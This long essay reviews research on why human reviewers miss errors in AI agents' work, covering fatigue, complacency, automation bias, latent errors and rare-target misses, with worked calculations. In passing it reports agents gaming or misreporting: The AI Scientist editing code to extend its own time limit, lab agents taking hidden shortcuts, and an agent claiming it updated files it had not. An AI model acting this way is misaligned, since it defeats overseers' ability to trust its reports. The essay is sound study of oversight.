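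Feeling tired does not necessarily mean missing more errors, and Fan and colleagues did not track the share of errors that people caught as the session went on. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) did not track it either. Students had 30 minutes to work through three tasks at their own pace. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the first task, but by the third, those without AI were spending nearly twice as long as those with it, and three of the AI users finished it in under a minute. The AI users may have been tired, or they may have learned that ChatGPT would do the task for them.

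*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, as a sign that attention may be fading. Review software already records both, so this is easy to track. But reviewers also speed up as they get to know a codebase, and in one coding experiment people caught more errors in the second round than in the first. A better test would give several reviewers the same changes in different orders and compare how often they catch a particular error when it comes early versus late.

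The same paper recommends dividing long reviews into shifts and rotating people between tasks. The laboratory evidence supports breaks and suggests short ones may be enough. Feedback helps too. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Their loss of sensitivity was large without feedback (a standardised effect of 1.09) and much smaller with it (0.40). Feedback is harder to arrange for the developer with 40 changes, since nobody knows that afternoon which errors she missed.

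She may also miss fewer errors from a decrement than from giving up. Suppose the 40 changes contain 10 errors, spread evenly, and she has a 70% chance of catching each one. She will find seven on average. If that chance falls to 55% for the second 20 changes, a fall at least as steep as the one in Mackworth's first half hour, she will find 6.25. If she approves the second 20 without reading them, she will find 3.5.

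## Complacency after repeated success

A developer who approves an agent's last 20 changes of the day without reading them may be tired. She may also have decided that reading them is a waste of time, because the first 20 were fine and so were the 40 she read the day before. She is complacent if she checks the agent less than its real error rate warrants.

Complacency depends on a person's experience with the system, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long they have been at the task. After a week's holiday the developer is rested, but she still remembers that the agent is usually right, so she may skip reviewing even the first change of the morning.

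Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. Suppose the developer does read the billing function and notices that it contains nothing about refunds. According to the agent's summary, the totals are correct, so she assumes that another part of the program handles refunds and approves the change. She checked the code, so she was not complacent, but she trusted the summary over what she had seen. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, because someone who doesn't look at the evidence has little reason to doubt the advice.

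### Steady automation and a busy operator

The best-known experiment on complacency is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automated routine that detected malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

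The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

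A vigilance decrement cannot explain the gap on its own, because both groups had spent the same time watching. The constant group also included people whose automation was consistently poor, so automation may make people less watchful by being predictable, even if it is not very good.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a possible mechanism, using a neural network model of an operator. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effect of varying the automation's reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the person from time to time. If so simple a model can do this, people may become complacent just by learning from what usually happens, without being lazy or overconfident.

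Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and persists despite simple practice. They also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention.

People who delegate to agents usually have competing tasks, because they delegate to free up time for other work. The developer might find most of the errors if reviewing were her only job, but still neglect it on a day with three meetings. The 1993 experiment is only loosely comparable. Its participants used the automation for two hours in total, while a developer may use the same agent for months. The participants could also see a failure by looking at the right display, whereas she can read the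 billing function closely and still miss the error.

### When less checking is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call an operator's behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). A pilot with four displays can look at only one at a time. Even if she divides her time optimally, some failures will appear on one display while she is looking at another. A missed failure is therefore not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often someone monitoring optimally would look and then show that the person looked less often.

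The objection also applies to code review. Suppose a change takes ten minutes to read, reading it catches 70% of errors, and a missed error takes five hours to fix. If 10% of the agent's changes contain an error, reading saves an average of 21 minutes of repair time per change, so it is worth doing. If only 1% do, it saves about two minutes, and a developer who rightly spends the ten minutes on something else will miss errors without being complacent.

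*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this standard to existing data from a flight simulation. It calculated the penalty for each way of dividing attention and found that the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time, and the article concludes that this does not fit an explanation based on complacency.

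Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that complacency has to be judged against a standard, and pointed to experiments that had one. Participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and researchers recorded which readings each participant opened before accepting a diagnosis. Many opened fewer than they needed to verify it. This answers part of the objection, but full verification is a demanding standard. If the aid is nearly always right, even an optimal monitor might not verify every diagnosis.

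The objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "complacent", but it does not explain the 1993 result. If the best strategy does not depend on reliability, people should have monitored automation of constant and varying reliability in the same way, and they evidently did not.

A developer, like anyone who uses an agent, knows only about the errors that somebody has found, so she doesn't know the agent's actual error rate. She could justifiably stop reading its work if the rate were 1%, but not if it were 10%.

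### How checking less makes an agent look better

The calculation in this part is a simple derivation with made-up numbers, not a published finding. Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's tasks contain an error. A share $v$ of these errors reveal themselves, for example by crashing the program, and reviews catch a share $c$ of the rest. The error rate that the person sees is then

$$p_{\text{seen}} = p\,[v + (1-v)c]$$

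Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks, $p$ is 10% and $v$ is 20%. The agent makes 100 errors, 20 of which are apparent without review. If $c$ is 40%, the developer's reviews catch 32 of the other 80, so she knows of 52 errors and sees an error rate of 5.2%. If she becomes busy and $c$ falls to 10%, her reviews catch only 8, so she knows of 28 errors and sees a rate of 2.8%.

The agent is no better than before, and the number of undetected errors has risen from 48 to 72. But if the developer thinks she is checking as carefully as ever, she will conclude that the agent makes little more than half as many errors as it used to, which gives her a reason to check even less.

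The error rate she sees cannot fall to zero, because some errors become obvious without checking. With these numbers, if she stops checking, an agent that gets 10% of its tasks wrong appears to get only 2% wrong. Seeing one of those errors may make her more careful for a while.

Drivers are much less exposed to this problem. When a car drifts out of its lane, the error becomes apparent whether or not the driver was paying attention, so $v$ is close to 1. When $v$ is exactly 1, the formula gives $p$ for any value of $c$, and the driver sees the true error rate.

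For agents, $v$ depends on the kind of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that errors in software surface quickly, whereas verifying legal work requires a qualified practitioner. Suppose 60% of errors reveal themselves in a software project and 5% in a law firm, and $p$ is 10% in both. When $c$ falls from 40% to 10%, the visible rate falls from 7.6% to 6.4% in the software project and from 4.3% to about 1.5% in the law firm, so the lawyers would get a much more misleading impression of improvement. Software can contain quiet errors too, as the billing function shows, so $v$ may vary as much between tasks as between professions.

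Why $c$ fell also matters, because $c$ is the product of coverage (the share of the work a person examines) and the detection probability, $r$. Suppose the developer used to read half of the 1,000 changes and catch 80% of the quiet errors in them, which makes $c$ 40%. If she now reads a random one in eight just as carefully, $c$ is 10%. She used to find 32 errors in 500 changes and now finds 8 in 125, which is 6.4% both times. If she divides the errors she finds by the number of changes she reads, the drop in errors found won't mislead her.

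This does not work if she reads every change but has started to skim. If $r$ falls from 40% to 10%, she finds 8 errors in 1,000 changes instead of 32. She would see the same drop if $r$ stayed at 40% and the agent made a quarter as many quiet errors, so she cannot tell from her own review record which has happened.

### Physicians who did not notice a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. They recruited 48 people, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations.

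The physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired the audio of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Requiring people to answer first is called cognitive forcing, and is meant to stop them from simply adopting the AI's answer.

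The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Some physicians gave an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of those initial answers did not decline significantly, so fatigue or a vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation. The physicians could still classify the sounds, but wrong recommendations led some of them to abandon correct answers.

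Cognitive forcing, which meant having physicians answer before they saw the recommendation, did not help overall. On the last ten sounds, those who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that forcing makes performance worse, but better evidence that answering first is not a reliable protection.

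After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers had dropped by the third set of sounds, while trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

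The procedure gave the physicians no feedback on which answers were right, so they could judge the AI mainly by how often they disagreed with it. Suppose a physician working alone gets 75% of sounds right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about three sounds in ten, and with a 50% accurate one on about five in ten. She could easily attribute that rise to chance. And if she believes the AI is 96% accurate, each disagreement will look to her like her own mistake.

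The trial only partly tests complacency. The AI performed well for only ten sounds, so most of the physicians' trust must have come from its advertised accuracy, and changing a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation is automation bias. The physicians also did not defer to the AI completely. They were less accurate than the AI on the first ten sounds, so they sometimes rejected good advice, and they were more accurate than it later. Months of good results might have made them more trusting. A real malfunction would also probably be less extreme than an AI that is wrong every time, and therefore harder to notice.

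### Checking less or checking differently

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to intervene when the automation fails. For example, a developer who has not written billing code for two years may no longer think about refunds when she reviews it.

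Mitchell and her co-authors add that training could make this worse. AI developers often use people's approval as a sign that the system did well, so a tired reviewer who approves a confident summary without checking it rewards the system for writing it. In the 1,000-task example, a drop in $c$ from 40% to 10% would raise the number of quiet errors that pass review from 48 to 72, and training could count all 72 as successes. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

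They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and following a plan of many steps is harder than judging a web page. The filtered record may be another reason for doubt, because people learn how far to trust a tool by finding out when it was wrong. Someone who follows a search result to a closed restaurant discovers the error on arrival, but the developer may never learn about the refunds.

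Anthropic is more optimistic, and thinks experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often because they have changed strategy. This interpretation has some merit, since a new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while an experienced user who no longer sees the prompts has to interrupt to stop it. Giving up the prompts may also free up her time for more important checks.

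But the rise in interruptions is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same study, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. It also mentions that they may be setting more ambitious tasks, which could raise the number of interruptions without any improvement in oversight. Suppose a new user's agent visibly goes wrong in 10% of turns and she interrupts half of those, or 5% of all turns. An experienced user gives the agent harder work, so it visibly goes wrong in 30% of turns, and he interrupts three in ten of those, or 9% of all turns. He interrupts more often than she does but lets a larger share of the problems pass.

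*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and treats a decline as a possible sign that they are giving in. But reviewers also disagree less with an agent that has improved, so the decline is as ambiguous as the rise in interruptions. Neither figure can show whether reviewers have become complacent without an independent estimate of how many errors there were to find.

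Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, write that a person can intervene before a failure becomes serious only if they know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, and are able to control it. Experience with an agent probably improves users' knowledge of its abilities and limits, because they learn how it usually behaves. It helps much less with observation, especially if users have stopped reading the agent's individual actions.

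Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. The team examines the agents' results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed a task until a closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also describe The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who looked only at the finished experiment could easily have taken it for a success.

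Passi is an author of both critical works, so they are not independent, and neither measures how many errors users miss as they gain experience. But they identify a weakness in the optimistic interpretation, since people can interrupt only when they notice a problem. An experienced user may get better at stopping an agent editing the wrong folder, yet miss more functions that leave out refunds because she has stopped reading the code.

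## Errors that give no sign of themselves

A developer may read every line of the billing function and still approve it without noticing that it omits refunds, because every line does what it appears to do. The omission is a latent error, meaning one that is already in the work but shows no sign until someone looks for it or it causes harm. People call errors latent for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

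Some errors go unnoticed because nobody has looked at the output. For example, an agent might print dollar signs on bills that should be in pounds, and the developer might approve the change without opening a bill. Anyone who opened one would see the mistake, so she would find it just by checking more of the agent's output.

Sometimes people check an agent's work in a way that cannot reveal the error. If the agent's tests for a billing function include only purchases, the function will pass whether or not it handles refunds. Rerunning those tests won't help, so the developer needs a test that includes a refund.

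Sometimes the harm comes late. People easily confuse late harm with invisibility because the two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a colleague notices the missing refunds on Tuesday, everyone knows about the error weeks before the bills go out. Code that leaks customers' addresses does harm from the moment it goes live, even if nobody finds out for a year.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a real error that the existing checks could not detect. An agent made by Lovable, a company whose software builds apps from written instructions, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 apps were built and published with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Trying to get in as an unauthorized user would probably have revealed the problem in a minute.

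Other errors are invisible to anyone who lacks particular knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed code with planted bugs that violated only the conventions of a profession. One function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. The code is consistent, so a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how obscure the convention was.

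### Active and latent failures

The word "latent" comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) defines active failures as errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people at the controls. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant until something triggers it. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, the crew's oversight was an active failure, while management's long-standing pressure to keep to a tight schedule was a latent one.

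The billing function fits part of this definition, since the missing refunds do no harm until a customer returns a coat. But Reason was mainly interested in organisations, and thought latent failures came mostly from designers, managers and others far from the controls. He estimated that operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes in one analysis of events at nuclear plants. He might have been more interested in a company policy of releasing any change that passes its tests than in the faulty function.

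AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, follows Reason in its glossary entry *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*. The entry's example of a latent error is a hospital that uses several types of infusion pump, which makes it more likely that someone will program one wrongly. Everyone in the hospital can see the pumps, and buying them may have been sensible. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote of latent "conditions" instead, and pointed out that the decisions behind them need not be mistakes. A latent error in an agent's work is a narrower category, because it is always a hidden mistake.

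Reason also argued that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, whereas the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee. This helps a manager, who can find a bad release policy by reading it, more than it helps the developer, who has to know what to look for.

### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

*Looks Fine to Me* tracked 36 people as they caught or missed such errors. They were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote one function. In two tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the remaining two, it failed those checks, and a comment revealed the problem.

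Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, which was nearly identical to the billing function, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. In another task, the agent merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended, and only 1 of 12 fixed that. The refund result may overstate how likely the developer is to catch the error, because the task description mentioned refunds and the developer's own instructions might not.

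Of the 72 silent-defect cases, 71 had a usable outcome. The table shows how many reached each step, with the billing task as an example.

| Step | Cases | What it could look like in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | The function ignores refunds |
| Did some evaluation beyond the required checks | 65 | Reran the example supplied with the task |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | Tried a cancelled charge |
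| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | Entered a £40 charge and a £40 refund, and got £40 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | Realised that the total should be zero |
| Fixed it | 26 | Subtracted the refund and ran the code again |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this route, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Very few people did nothing. The most common failure, in 25 cases, was to do some extra evaluation without examining anything specific to the task. Many participants reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to check. In five cases people produced the evidence but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

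The result therefore depends on what counts as success. Participants found the error in 32 of 71 cases, including the two outside the main route, which gives a detection probability, $r$, of about 0.45. If success also requires fixing the error, the figure is 0.39.

### Confidence, time and practice

People who missed a defect were usually unaware of it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident as the people who had fixed the defect, so a team could not use confidence to decide which changes need a second reviewer.

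Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. But some of the extra five minutes went to repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference does not show that reviewers who make themselves spend ten minutes will find more.

Success rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second, whereas a vigilance decrement would have lowered it. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. About 91% of participants did some extra evaluation in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Participants may have learned to aim their checks better. They may also have worked out that the tasks contained traps, as one of them said.

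Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence that people don't learn to catch errors like these just by delegating often.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Complacency may have returned after a single success, but the evidence is too weak to design a review process around. The 11 cases came from only six people and the 24 from 12 others, so a few weak programmers in the smaller group could account for much of the gap. The gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but participants did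 about equally well overall before and after a visible failure.

The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could have made participants more or less careful than usual. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, which should have made people suspicious. But nobody would receive a wrong bill if a participant was careless, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low.

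### Making an error visible

A driver can see a stationary lorry without having thought about lorries beforehand, but a reviewer usually has to think of a test that would reveal an error, run it and interpret the result.

Closer attention may not help a reviewer who has no test that would reveal the error. If she runs a billing function only on purchases, a correct version and one that ignores refunds print the same total. She can't tell them apart from that output, so her sensitivity, $d'$, is zero on this evidence.

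The detection probability on the main route in *Looks Fine to Me* can be split into two parts:

$$r = e \times s$$

Here $e$ is the chance that the reviewer produces evidence that exposes the error, and $s$ is the chance that she recognises the error once she has that evidence. In the experiment, $e$ was 35 out of 71, or 0.49, and $s$ was 30 out of 35, or 0.86, so $r$ was 0.42. If everyone who produced the evidence had recognised the error, $r$ would have risen only to 0.49. If everyone had produced the evidence and $s$ had stayed the same, $r$ would have risen to 0.86. That second figure is probably too high, because people who think of the right test may also be better at interpreting it. Even so, helping reviewers choose tests looks more promising than telling them to study the results harder.

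Some road hazards are also hidden. A driver can't see a child behind a parked van, but a good driver slows down anyway because someone might be there. This takes imagination, as choosing a test does. But slowing down helps no matter what is behind the van, whereas testing a cancelled charge does not reveal a missing refund. The driver also gets a signal without having to do anything if the child steps out.

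A corroded brake pipe is a closer match to the billing function. The brakes may feel normal until the pipe bursts, and watching the road won't reveal the corrosion. A mechanic has to put the car on a ramp and inspect the pipe.

Many agent errors, by contrast, are obvious. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, including one about an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In a less obvious case, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, and the user discovered only later that it had left one unchanged.

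The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of 23 kinds of failure. Users rated the kinds they considered most serious as the hardest to notice, but these are opinions about scenarios and don't measure what people notice. The same users also reported which failures they had experienced. Of the 16 asked about excessive flattery, 13 had encountered it, while only 1 of the 14 asked about exposure of private information had known an agent to do this. Leaks may be rarer, but users can report only the ones they found out about.

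Driving and delegated work both involve some errors that produce their own signal and some that do not. But a driver watching the road deals mostly with hazards that will become apparent, while someone reviewing finished work cannot count on errors becoming apparent.

### Do people look for counterexamples?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that AI models had made on their own. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, such as that a bill equals purchases minus refunds. In the study, 86 programmers each saw ten short functions with model-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

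In the most lopsided case, a function that returned the items two lists had in common, 92% of programmers accepted the correct assertion but only 10% rejected the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion failed when the first list contained the same item twice. Testing such a list would have exposed the problem, but programmers had to think of trying it.

Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning on 50 judgements. They thought the assertion was wrong in 29, and in 18 of those they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they were already suspicious and used the example to confirm their suspicion. This suggests that a reviewer doesn't think of a test until she is suspicious, even though the test would give her a reason for suspicion. The sample is small, and the researchers chose some of the functions because people had found them difficult.

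Programmers took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. They didn't have to repair anything, so these times are clearer evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that catching an error takes extra work. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

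The assertions came from older OpenAI models, and the researchers chose functions for which a model had written both a correct and an incorrect assertion. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors programmers catch in the output of current agents.

### Experts and planted errors

Experts also miss errors when they have good evidence. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's ratings and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They excluded eight of these from the analysis because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video, which left 26. The researchers told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not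 that some errors were planted.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst, or the reverse. Experts who had watched and rated the video themselves still missed 45% of them.

The programmers' catch rate of 49% looks slightly better than the experts' 44%, but the programmers also rejected 26% of correct assertions. A rough calculation from the pooled rates gives a $d'$ of about 0.6 for the programmers and 1.1 for the experts, so the experts were better at telling good from bad, but they needed more evidence before they objected. The tasks were too different to support much of a conclusion about the two professions, but the comparison shows why catch rates should be reported with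 false alarm rates.

Dong and colleagues add that experts often noticed a bad AI score without changing their own. An expert whose original rating was right had no reason to change it, so this is less worrying than it sounds. More troubling, all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in one video as essentially correct, even though it put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake. One expert had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

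### When the process looks reasonable

Reviewers who have no direct evidence about a result often judge the agent's steps instead. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to imagine returning to a task that a web-browsing agent had finished. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed logical. The developer could say the same of the billing function, since fetching a customer's purchases and adding them up is a reasonable procedure.

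The way the software presented the agent's work seemed to affect how many errors participants caught. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But each format was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. A line such as "assumes no refunds" would save a reviewer much of the effort of finding an error, if somebody thought to include it. In a later test with 12 people, an interface based on the list helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

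People can also catch a small share of errors for reasons unrelated to skill. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with several AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents in three experiments. The agents were also checking one another, and a person can't find an error that an agent has already corrected. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

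Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was at the appointment can compare the draft with what she remembers, and a misheard drug name may look odd. Omissions may be harder to catch. If the draft leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned, every sentence in it can still be true, so she has to notice that the allergy is missing.

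## Why rare errors are missed

A reviewer who knows how to test for an error may still miss it because such errors are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

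The prevalence effect is distinct from both the vigilance decrement and complacency. A rested screener who looks at every bag can still see something knife-shaped and decide that it is probably an umbrella, simply because she knows, from experience or from being told, that knives are rare.

The prevalence effect also occurs when the target stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners can examine an image until they choose to move on. Being able to reread a faulty line therefore does not protect a reviewer from this effect, even if it protects her from the vigilance decrement.

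Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained airport screeners to examine five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain some of this, since the fifth set came last.

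### How much evidence is enough

Signal detection theory offers an explanation in which the reviewer does nothing wrong. Imagine an ideal observer, a reviewer who makes the best possible use of her evidence. She works out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the change contains an error than if it is correct. She should object when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

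where $p$ is the share of changes that contain an error. Suppose the two costs are equal and she sees an odd line that is 20 times more common in faulty changes than in correct ones. If 10% of changes are faulty, the threshold is 9, so she should object. If 1% are faulty, the threshold is 99. The change is then still about 83% likely to be fine, and she should approve it.

Her hit rate follows from the threshold, $\beta$, and her sensitivity, $d'$:

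$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on the normal curve into a proportion. If $d'$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 9, $H$ is $\Phi(1 - 1.1)$, or about 46%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 changes at three error rates if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

| Changes with an error | Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
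|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 1 | 421 (84%) | 79 | 79 |
| 100 (10%) | 9 | 46 (46%) | 54 | 16 |
| 10 (1%) | 99 | 1 (10%) | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

Her sensitivity is the same in every row, and only her criterion changes. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold in the last row returns to 1 and she again catches 84% of errors. But she then also objects to 157 correct changes while catching about eight faulty ones.

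People seem to adjust less to low prevalence than an ideal observer would. An ideal observer who considered misses and false alarms equally bad, and who missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, would miss about 53% at 1%, whereas the people in the 2005 experiment missed 30%. They may have regarded misses as worse than false alarms, or been slow to adapt. Either way, a high miss rate for rare errors does not prove that a reviewer is careless.

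Experiments support the explanation that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

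### Stopping too soon

People also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that how often targets appear affects both how much evidence people require about each item and how long they search before answering "no". Eye-tracking supports this, with people looking at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

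A developer who has found no errors in the first 100 lines of a change might skim the other 200. This is also complacency if the real error rate is high enough to justify reading them carefully.

Habit can also cause misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people who get so used to answering "no target" that they sometimes do it before they have finished looking. Someone who has approved 200 harmless permission prompts in a row could easily approve a harmful one before they have finished reading it.

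A recent experiment suggests that inattention may be the main reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, also accounting for how often a T appeared did little to improve the explanation of the results.

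If that is right, the prevalence effect has more in common with the attention lapses behind the vigilance decrement than the criterion account implies. But Dewis and colleagues still think prevalence has some direct effect, and there are two reasons to agree. Rarity did not clearly increase mind wandering on searches with no target, which made up 90% of the rare-target group's searches. Participants also received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts less without it.

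### When more reviewers do not help

Asking several people and going with the majority can increase the share of rare cases that are missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images showed blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell. Students who knew that only 10% of the images showed blasts missed 51.1% of the blast images on average. The miss rate was even higher under majority voting, and it rose with the number of voters.

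When each reviewer misses most errors, a majority vote misses even more. If three reviewers each catch 46% of errors independently, a majority vote catches 44%. If each catches 10%, it catches less than 3%.

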